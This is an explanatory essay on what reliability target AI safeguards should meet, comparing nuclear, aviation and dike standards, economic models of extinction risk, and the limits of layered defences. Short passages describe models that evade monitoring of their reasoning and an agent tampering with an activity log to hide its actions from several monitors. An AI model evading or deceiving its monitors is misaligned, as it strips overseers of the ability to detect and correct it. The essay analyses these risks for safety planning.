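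| IEC 61508 | Failure of a safety system, boundary of levels 2 and 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Demand | Per demand |
| US nuclear weapons | Detonation in normal conditions | 1 in a billion | Warhead lifetime | Overall, per system |
| US nuclear weapons | Detonation in an accident | 1 in a million | Accident | Per demand |
| Mars sample return | Release of one unsterilised particle | 1 in a million | Mission | Overall, for an earlier event |

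The fair comparisons for a per-demand target are the containment objective, the boundary in IEC 61508 and the limit for a warhead in an accident, which range from one nine to six. A reactor's last barrier can be weak because core melts are meant to be very rare, whereas a warhead has almost no other protection if its own safety features fail. An AI monitor with other safeguards behind it is more like the containment building. If the monitor is the only protection against a superintelligence, it is more like the warhead, and three nines looks lax.

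The nuclear power goals are the closest match for a yearly target that covers the whole risk, and all of them are stricter than 99.9 percent. People are most likely to quote the one-in-a-billion figure for aviation, but it is the least comparable because it covers a single failure condition for a single hour.

Most of these limits also leave out adversaries. The nuclear safety goals excluded sabotage, and the Walske criteria cover malfunctions and accidents but not deliberate attempts to set off a warhead. Accidental failures such as metal fatigue don't involve anyone searching for weak points, but terrorists look for gaps in a model's safeguards, and a model with its own aims might too. These industries therefore offer less guidance on AI risks that involve a deliberate opponent.

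### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies mostly define their limits by what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon. A company whose model crosses one of these capability thresholds must add safeguards or hold back the release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold could require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

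A risk threshold directly limits risk, which is what people care about, and it puts different dangers on one scale. A company that sets capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after it has built the model, that a risk is acceptable.

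But a capability is much easier to test than a risk. Testers can give a model a set of laboratory problems and score its answers. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know about the attackers. Companies have little data on past incidents, and some of the relevant intelligence is available only to governments.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk. It would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capabilities to the harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk becomes too high.

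Suppose a company sets its risk threshold at an added 0.1 percent chance of a successful biological attack each year, and estimates that five groups will seriously attempt one. A model that raises each group's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points adds about 0.05 percent to the yearly risk, which is within the limit. A more capable model that raises it by 0.1 percentage points adds about 0.5 percent, which is five times the limit. The company therefore places its capability threshold between the two models. To release the more capable one, it needs safeguards that stop at least 80 percent of these attempts.

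As in the chemical plant, the required reliability comes from the tolerable risk and the expected demands. Here it is well below 99.9 percent, but the company would need 99.9 percent if there were 1,000 groups instead of the estimated five.

This sensitivity is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. Their compromise makes daily decisions easier because staff can check a model against a list of abilities. The uncertainty remains, since the list is only as good as the risk model used to produce it. They also found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and not how likely that was, so those thresholds have no stated connection to any level of risk.

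For a danger that exists without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the added risk. But the baseline for measuring that addition is hard to choose. If each company measures the risk its model adds to a world that already contains its competitors' models, each might find that its own model adds very little, even while the total risk keeps rising.

Companies also can't simply borrow a level of risk from another industry. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from one another and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Copying has produced some agreement on the risk to an individual, and many regulators limit it to one in a million per year. Limits on accidents that kill many people vary much more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a survey they cite found that British regulators of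 dangerous-goods transport considered a yearly probability of one in a million acceptable, while Swiss regulators of fixed installations and tunnels considered one in a billion unacceptable.

### What AI developers have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways, and most chose capabilities.

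The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes the same approach. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability for each serious risk, explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. The tier definitions may include risk estimates. The code does not specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

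OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets the EU code and California's law. It uses California's thresholds for deaths and damage, which are much lower than those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, and the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

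OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it gives no number for acceptable. It says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it has some kind of estimate that it could compare with a numerical limit. The decision to deploy rests on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

Some of OpenAI's rules are cautious in ways that don't depend on a probability. The company treats the abilities it finds in a test as a minimum, since users may later get more out of the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. These rules protect against underestimating a model, but an outsider can't tell from them whether the company is accepting a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

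The tiers for loss of control are the most relevant to Nanda's argument and the least settled, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. A second-tier model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. With a third-tier model, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control, so a claim that monitoring such a model was 99.9 percent reliable would contradict the tier's definition.

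Anthropic rates risk in words. It called the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that it sees more risk in the newer model. Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the company thinks the risk is twice as high or a hundred times as high.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did publish numerical limits in the August 2025 version of its risk management framework. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with dangerous weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure called MASK. Taken as reliabilities, these are 1.3 nines and 0.3 nines. But they are scores on sets of test questions, and they don't limit the probability of a catastrophe. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can ask more than 20 times.

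Like OpenAI, other AI developers do little to define how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a December 2025 assessment by the organisation SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk it will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

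SaferAI's researchers helped write the risk management scheme that the criteria come from, so a low score partly means that a company follows a different scheme. The assessment also covers what companies promise, not what they do. Neither point much affects the finding on risk tolerance, since anyone can check the frameworks for a number.

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid setting a numerical limit. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to keep risk below 1 in 1,000 would give regulators a definite limit to check, and a company could break it much more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

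### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared AI with nuclear power at an event during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Indian newspaper Mint (2026). He said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He also said that some AI companies publicly put the risk of human extinction from their technology at 10 to 20 percent, and that engineers at leading companies had told him 60 or 70 percent. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

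The factor doesn't follow from the other numbers. Risks of 10 and 70 percent are 1 million and 7 million times a limit of one in 10 million. A factor of 10 million would require certain extinction, and 50 million would require a probability of 500 percent. Russell may have been thinking of a limit of one in 100 million, for which factors of 10 to 50 million would correspond to risks of 10 to 50 percent.

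His nuclear limit is also stricter than the main figures that regulators use. The US benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is a thousand times looser. According to Koessler and colleagues, British regulators treat a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A European limit of one in 10 million may exist for a particular kind of accident, but Russell does not say in Mint's report which failure he means.

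The nuclear limit also covers one year, while the AI estimates have no stated period and presumably cover decades. If the risk is spread evenly over 25 years, a total of 10 percent becomes about 0.4 percent a year, and 70 percent becomes about 4.7 percent a year. The ratio of the AI estimates to the nuclear limit of one in 10 million then falls to between 42,000 and 470,000.

The British limits allow a fairer comparison because they apply to an individual's risk of death, and a risk of extinction is an equal risk of death for everyone. Assuming the same 25 years, the estimates Russell quotes are between 42 and 470 times the level British regulators consider unacceptable. Even the forecasting tournament's much lower estimate of 3 percent this century, about 0.04 percent a year, is four times that level.

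So Russell is right about the direction, but his ratio is far too large. The comparison still depends entirely on the estimates of AI risk and does not confirm them. A reactor's failure probability comes from a detailed analysis of its parts, many with known failure rates, whereas the AI figures are personal beliefs. Some come from engineers Russell did not name, who may not be typical of their colleagues. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who was on the same panel, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

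The comparison shows that if the people building AI believe their own estimates, they are accepting a risk that regulators would not allow a power plant to impose on its neighbours. A 99.9 percent target would not automatically remove this inconsistency. As a yearly target for preventing extinction, it allows a risk of 1 in 1,000 each year, ten times the British limit for a single plant. The target would have to cover a decade to meet that limit, and a thousand years to reach the level that British regulators consider broadly acceptable.

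## Choosing the limit by weighing harms against benefits

A limit copied from aviation or nuclear power reflects the cost of safety and the damage from a failure in that industry. The alternative is to calculate a limit from the costs and potential losses of the case at hand. The Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig did this for sea dikes in the 1950s, and others have since tried something similar for AI.

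### How high to build a dike

On 1 February 1953, the North Sea broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. Engineers had once built each dike to withstand the highest flood observed there. But a higher flood is always possible, so any dike leaves some risk, and somebody has to decide how much to accept. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, looked for the dike height that minimises the combined cost of dikes and floods.

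Tide records from the Hook of Holland suggested that each extra metre of dike divides the chance of a flood by about the same factor. If p₀ is the yearly chance at the present height, the chance after adding h metres is

p = p₀e^(−αh)

where a larger α means that the chance falls faster. Each metre costs k guilders. A flood destroys everything inside the dike, worth V guilders, so the expected loss is pV a year. To cover all future losses, the government could set up a fund that earns interest at a rate δ, and the fund would need pV/δ guilders. Apart from a fixed cost of starting work, the total is

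C = kh + p₀e^(−αh)V/δ

The first term rises with height and the second falls. The total is lowest where a little more height costs exactly as much as the expected losses it prevents, which is where the derivative is zero:

k − αpV/δ = 0

p* = kδ/(αV)

Van Dantzig's most cautious estimates were 42 million guilders for k, 10 billion guilders for V, 2.6 for α and 2 percent for δ (interest minus the growth of wealth). They give

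p* = (42 million × 0.02) ÷ (2.6 × 10 billion) ≈ 1/31,000 a year

At their existing height of 4.25 metres, the dikes had a 0.38 percent chance of flooding each year. Raising them by 1.83 metres would cost 77 million guilders and reduce that chance to 1 in 31,000. It would also shrink the fund for future losses from 1.9 billion guilders to 16 million. Another 10 centimetres would cost 4.2 million and save only 3.7 million, so it wouldn't be worth building.

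The best failure probability is inversely proportional to V, the loss from a flood. If the land were worth ten times as much, the best dike would have a tenth of the flood risk, which adds one nine to the target. With the same building costs, a target of 99.9 percent a year would suit land worth about 320 million guilders, but for land worth 10 billion it allows a failure probability 31 times too high. Eijgenraam (2009), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, corrected one part of van Dantzig's analysis. Van Dantzig had kept the flood probability fixed after each round of building, but in a growing economy the expected yearly loss should stay within a constant range, so the permitted probability has to fall as the country gets richer.

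The result depends on how much each extra nine costs. For a dike, each one takes another 89 centimetres of height and costs 37 million guilders, however many the dike already has. Nobody knows what a nine costs for an AI safeguard, and if Nanda is right, a third nine against a superintelligence would require a breakthrough. Without one, people could reduce the risk further only by delaying the technology or giving it up, which would mean forgoing benefits. This is why calculations for AI mostly weigh risk against benefits rather than against the cost of better safeguards.

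Van Dantzig acknowledged that his method left out human lives, which he didn't know how to value. Doubling V to allow for them would value each life at about a million guilders, based on the figures for the 1953 flood. He thought this far too high as a general norm, but any sum that seemed acceptable would have raised the dikes by only about a centimetre. He doubled V anyway and wrote that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose the factor. The choice affects the height of the dike less than the probability, since doubling V halves p* but adds only 27 centimetres.

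He also saw that if the flood were big enough, the loss would stop growing in proportion to the flooded area. Past some unknown point, the country would no longer have the resources to recover, and a still larger flood would end its "whole national existence". He thought nothing more could be said about this case.

### The expected toll of a 0.1 percent risk

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction has an expected toll of about 8 million lives. That figure is an average over a 99.9 percent chance that nobody dies and a 0.1 percent chance that everyone does.

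The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives the same calculation for a reduction in risk in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), where he explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He wrote that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He must mean percentage points, for example a fall from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, because reducing a 10 percent risk by a thousandth would save about 800,000.

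Economists price such risks by looking at what people pay to avoid small chances of death. A typical American figure is $10 million per life, which makes a 0.1 percent risk of death worth $10,000 per person, or about three months of average consumption. That is a large cost to impose on everyone, but a technology that doubled incomes would repay it within months. An expected toll of 8 million lives is therefore not enough to determine whether a 0.1 percent risk is too high, because the benefits also matter.

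### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the long-run American rate, but that each year of using it carries the same chance x of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

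v ≤ g/x

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With 10 percent growth, the highest tolerable risk at the start is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent a year. If the risk is 2 percent, the society should stop immediately. If it is 1 percent, the society should continue until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

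How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists describe with a parameter γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. With a high γ, well-off people gain little from more growth but still have their lives to lose, so v rises quickly.

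At an extinction risk of 1 percent a year and γ = 1, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the best period is 4.5 years, for a 57 percent gain in consumption and a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 3, it is 2.4 years, with a 2 percent chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent to illustrate the trade-off.

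In his second model, everyone faces a single chance of extinction when society adopts AI, rather than a yearly risk, and Jones calculates the highest chance worth taking. This is the model to compare with a 99.9 percent target, if that target means the overall chance that launching a powerful AI doesn't end in extinction.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
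|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption barely raises the acceptable risk, because well-being then has a ceiling and rich people are already near it. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a great deal, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 years to 200.

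Every figure in the table is at least 19 times the 0.1 percent the target permits, so by this calculation 99.9 percent is too strict. A higher γ could lower the figures to 0.1 percent, but with 10 percent growth and no gain in lifespan, γ would have to be about 12, four times the highest value in the table.

The result depends most on the assumption that society must adopt AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that waiting might be better if safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to allow a pause and later corrected an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases. A society that can wait might refuse a 2 percent risk that it would accept if the alternative were never having AI.

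Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

### People alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches much higher figures than Jones by concentrating on lifespan. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ordinary ageing and disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could prevent most of those deaths.

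He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average if

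(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would still be 33 percent.

These limits, like Jones's, assume that there will be no later chance to launch. In most of the paper, Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Delay has a cost too, since some people will die before the launch. With a constant yearly death rate m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it, and safety research that reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, his solution implies that the best risk at which to launch is

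(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

as long as the risk starts above that level. If it starts below, the best choice is to launch at once. In the model m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and m₁ is 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent each year, the best risk at launch is about 19 percent, and if research halves it every year, about 3 percent. For 0.1 percent to be worth waiting for, the risk would have to halve every ten days.

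Bostrom then adds refinements, such as discounting future years by 3 percent a year and assuming that people value a tenth century of life less than a first. With these and a better quality of life after the launch, the risk at launch in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ranges from 0.6 percent to about 71 percent, depending on the starting risk and the speed of research. Every result is above the 0.1 percent that a 99.9 percent target allows, so on these assumptions the target is much too strict for people now alive.

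Part of the haste comes from assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76 percent of the people alive. A short wait therefore means less than a third of the deaths the model implies. If m₀ is 0.76 percent and research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The target is still too strict, but by a smaller margin. The expected deaths from a 0.1 percent risk equal about seven weeks of ordinary deaths, so existing people would benefit from waiting up to about seven weeks to eliminate that risk.

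The conclusion also depends on the enormous gain in lifespan arriving soon after the launch and reaching nearly everyone. If medicine without superintelligence would slow ageing within a few decades, people could reasonably wait much longer. Bostrom accepts this, and he finds that interests differ even among people alive today. The old and the sick gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait for a safer one.

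His practical advice is less drastic than one might expect from the 97 percent figure. He recommends moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it fully, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the system itself. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to military projects. His analysis deliberately leaves out future generations, and in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he would not argue that this standpoint is morally correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered.

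### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Bostrom made the best-known case for giving this great weight in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He estimated that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people of normal lifespan could still live. That is over a million times the present population. If they count, a 0.1 percent risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten trillion lives, compared with eight million if only people alive today count. By van Dantzig's formula, a loss a million times larger requires a failure probability a million times smaller, which adds six nines to the target.

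On this view, much longer delays can be worthwhile. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years. At that rate, a reduction of 0.1 points would justify a delay of a million years, compared with seven weeks when only existing people count. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first bring existential risk down to a low level and keep it there, and only then decide what to do with its long future.

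Jones's model shows how much weight the future must have for 99.9 percent to be about right. His baseline discounts future well-being at a net 2 percent a year, so well-being 35 years from now counts half as much as well-being today. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, and γ is 2, the acceptable risk at that rate is 7.1 percent. It falls to 0.1 percent if the net discount rate is about 0.014 percent, at which it takes 4,900 years for the weight on well-being to halve. At lower rates, 99.9 percent is too lax, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as the rate does.

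But concern for the future can also raise the acceptable risk. When Jones combines a very low discount rate with an AI that halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. That calculation holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster for ever, and the model counts each additional person as a gain. In a simpler example, he fixes the number of births instead, so doubling lifespans only doubles the population. A society that maximizes total well-being then accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. Both results assume that only AI adopted now could ever lengthen lives this much, which someone thinking in thousands of years has little reason to assume.

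A stronger reason for haste is that humanity might die out from something else while it waits. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed that danger against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would end all other threats of extinction, that those threats now have a probability b of occurring each year, and that safety research reduces the AI risk at rate r. The best risk at which to launch is then

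b/(b + r)

If research cuts the AI risk by 10 percent a year and other threats pose a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the best level of AI risk at which to launch is about 0.9 percent, and a 99.9 percent target is too strict. If the other threats pose a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the best level is about 0.1 percent, and the target is about right. If they are rarer still, the target is too lax. So even someone who cares mainly about future generations can't choose a target without estimating how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. Delay might also increase those other dangers, or slow down the safety research it was meant to allow.

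### Consent

All these calculations add up gains and losses across people and ignore whether anyone agreed to the risk. Bostrom's heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone in the world, including people who had refused it and many who had never heard of the company. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as one criterion for accepting a risk, separate from a numerical limit, and note that risk limits tend to favour general welfare over individual liberty.

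Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, made the popular version of this objection on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* reports that she would expect people in general to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner does not justify "whole number percentage risks of completely destroying human civilisation".

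Her remark rules out most of the risks that Jones and Bostrom find acceptable. It doesn't rule out a risk of 0.1 percent, which is a tenth of the smallest whole-number percentage, but it doesn't suggest that she would accept one either. The remark is partly a prediction about what people would agree to, which a well-designed survey could test. She is also talking about getting the benefits sooner, so the alternative is delay. People might accept a larger risk if the alternative were never getting the benefits.

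A stricter version of the objection is that nobody may expose others to a risk of death without their permission, however small the risk or large the benefit. On that view, any target below 100 percent is too lax. But few people believe this about ordinary risks. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians without their consent, and every power station endangers its neighbours. A ban on superintelligence would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it, some of whom might die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, but that difference doesn't rule out every small risk.

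It is more workable to require a legitimate public body to approve the risk on behalf of the people exposed to it. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set such limits. If regulators applied the one-in-a-million yearly limit that many already use for individuals, a 0.1 percent risk taken in a single year would be a thousand times too high. They might allow more risk from a technology that could also save the lives of the people it endangers, as they do for medicines. But no national regulator represents everyone whom extinction would kill, so a legal limit in the country where a company operates would still leave most of those people without a say.

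## Combining several imperfect safeguards

A developer can try to meet a strict limit with several safeguards that each fall well short of it. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the model's answers and monitors how people use it, and each of these safeguards stops 90 percent of demands. If the failures are independent, so that the failure of one safeguard makes the others no more likely to fail, the chance that all three fail on the same demand is

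0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The company then has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping the catastrophe, although each safeguard alone has only a 90 percent chance. Engineers call this approach defence in depth and each safeguard a layer.

The sum also assumes that every layer applies to every demand and that one success is enough. A filter on a chatbot's answers, for example, isn't a layer against theft, because a thief can run a stolen copy without it. Independence is the hardest assumption to justify, and people were arguing about it long before anyone applied it to AI.

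### The leakage sum in missile defence

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called for research that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Most of the plans that followed had three layers of defence, which would attack Soviet missiles as they climbed, warheads as they coasted through space, and any warheads about to land. According to Reason's *A Down-to-Earth Guide to Star Wars*, some supporters envisioned each layer being 80 percent effective, so that together they would stop 99.2 percent of warheads.

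The physicist Ashton Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, took such a sum apart. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, had commissioned his paper. In his example, the layers let through 25, 15 and 10 percent of the warheads that reach them, which suggests that the whole system lets through about 0.4 percent:

0.25 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.00375

Carter thought this calculation unhelpful, partly because the share of warheads a layer misses usually rises with the size of the attack, most obviously when it runs out of interceptors. A failure in one layer can also cause a failure in the next. If the second layer has enough interceptors for 25 percent of the attack and the first lets through 50 percent, the second will perform worse than its designers calculated. The share of warheads that get through also doesn't determine how many targets survive,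 because the attacker can concentrate on some targets and the defender can choose which ones to save.

AI safeguards with limited capacity have the same problem. If a filter fails and a monitor suddenly raises ten times as many alerts as usual, reviewers have a tenth of the time for each one.

Carter also saw ways layers could help one another. Effective early layers might break up the carefully timed attacks that would otherwise overwhelm the last one. The attacker's methods for beating each layer must also be compatible. A trick for evading the first layer is less useful if it prevents a missile from releasing the decoys meant to confuse the second. Multiplying the layers' failure rates can therefore underestimate a layered defence as well as overestimate it.

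Carter illustrated the scale of a national missile defence with an attack by 1,400 missiles carrying ten warheads each. If each of three layers stopped 90 percent of the warheads that reached it, 14 of the 14,000 would get through, and the system would have stopped 99.9 percent. At half a megaton each, those 14 would carry seven megatons. Carter estimated that five megatons detonated over the ten largest American cities could kill several million people, so a defence that stopped 99.9 percent of the warheads could still fail to stop the catastrophe.

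Other critics doubted that the individual layers would work. In *The 99% Fallacy*, Evans (1985) objected to the US defence secretary's goal of a 99 percent effective system because no existing complex weapon came close. Even the army's TOW anti-tank missile hit stationary targets only 80 to 90 percent of the time in practice. This comparison matters less than whether the layers would fail independently, because three independent layers would need to be only about 78 percent effective each to stop 99 percent of warheads.

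In *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), the Office of Technology Assessment sketched a missile defence whose layers would all rely on the same battle-management computers to track objects, assign weapons and reassign missed targets. A serious software error could have disabled the whole defence at once. The agency noted that nobody could ever fully test such a system under operational conditions, and it concluded that protecting all or nearly all American cities against an unconstrained Soviet attack did not appear feasible.

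### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail for the same reason. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Nuclear engineers developed a simple way to allow for such failures in the 1970s, called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each layer's failures has a common cause and affects every layer at once, while the remaining failures are independent. If each layer fails with probability q, the chance that all n layers fail is approximately

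βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that every layer fails for its own reasons. For three layers with q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this comes to

0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107

The stack fails on 1.07 percent of demands, more than ten times the 0.1 percent the target allows, and the common cause accounts for nearly all of these failures.

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, β = 0 | Chance that all fail, β = 1% | Chance that all fail, β = 10% |
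|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | just over 0.1% | just over 1% |

Three of these layers only just meet the target when their failures are independent, so any β above zero makes them miss it. Raising β from zero to 1 percent adds 0.1 percentage points to the first term and subtracts only about 0.003 points from the second.

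A fourth layer creates enough margin for a β of up to about 0.9 percent. If β is 1 percent or more, no number of layers is enough, because the first term alone is at least 0.1 percent. Terence Tao's rule that independent precautions add their nines therefore no longer holds. However many layers the stack has, it can have at most −log₁₀ β more nines than a single layer, which is one extra nine when β is 10 percent.

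For hardware, engineers can estimate β from experience with similar equipment. AI developers lack a similar record of failures, but they can look for obvious shared causes. Three copies of one monitor have a β close to 1, because they share any hidden defect. Three different monitors reading the same activity log are better, but an agent that learned to tamper with the log could hide its actions from all of them.

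The model is crude because it leaves out causes of failure that disable only two of the three layers, and it treats β as fixed even though an attacker who studies the layers will look for weaknesses they share.

### Cases that are hard for every layer

Safeguards can fail together even if they share no parts and their builders worked separately. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why in a 1985 paper about programs that separate teams write to do the same job. Some cases are harder than others, so if one team's program fails on a case, another team's is more likely to fail on it too.

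Their model gives each case x a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a newly built program, or in our terms a new safeguard, would fail on it. Because the teams work separately, their failures on any particular case are independent, and two safeguards both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over cases and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs from case to case. The first term is what people calculate when they multiply the two failure rates. The variance is never negative, so the real chance of joint failure is higher than that unless every case is equally hard.

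Suppose one case in 100 defeats every layer that anyone could build, and each layer independently fails on one in 11 of the other cases. Each layer then stops 90 percent of all cases. But three layers would all fail on 1.07 percent of cases, and even a hundred layers would all fail on 1 percent.

Joint failures remain common even if every case can be stopped. Suppose each layer misses 5 percent of ordinary cases and 55 percent of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. Each layer again stops 90 percent of cases overall, but three layers all fail on 1.7 percent of cases. Meeting the target would take eight layers.

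Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw on the same range of possible designs. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to deliberately different designs, where cases that are hard for one design may be easy for another. If one safeguard misses 20 percent of chemical weapons requests and no cyberattack requests, while another misses 20 percent of cyberattack requests and no chemical weapons requests, each may miss 10 percent overall, but they never miss the same request. The best second safeguard is therefore the one that catches the most of what the first misses, which may not be the one with the lowest overall failure rate.

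### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several people each write a version of the same program, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. Some proponents expected the combination to be so reliable that each version would need less testing.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simulated missile defence. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference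 program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, including two cases where eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been about 126 shared failures, and a difference that large is practically impossible by chance.

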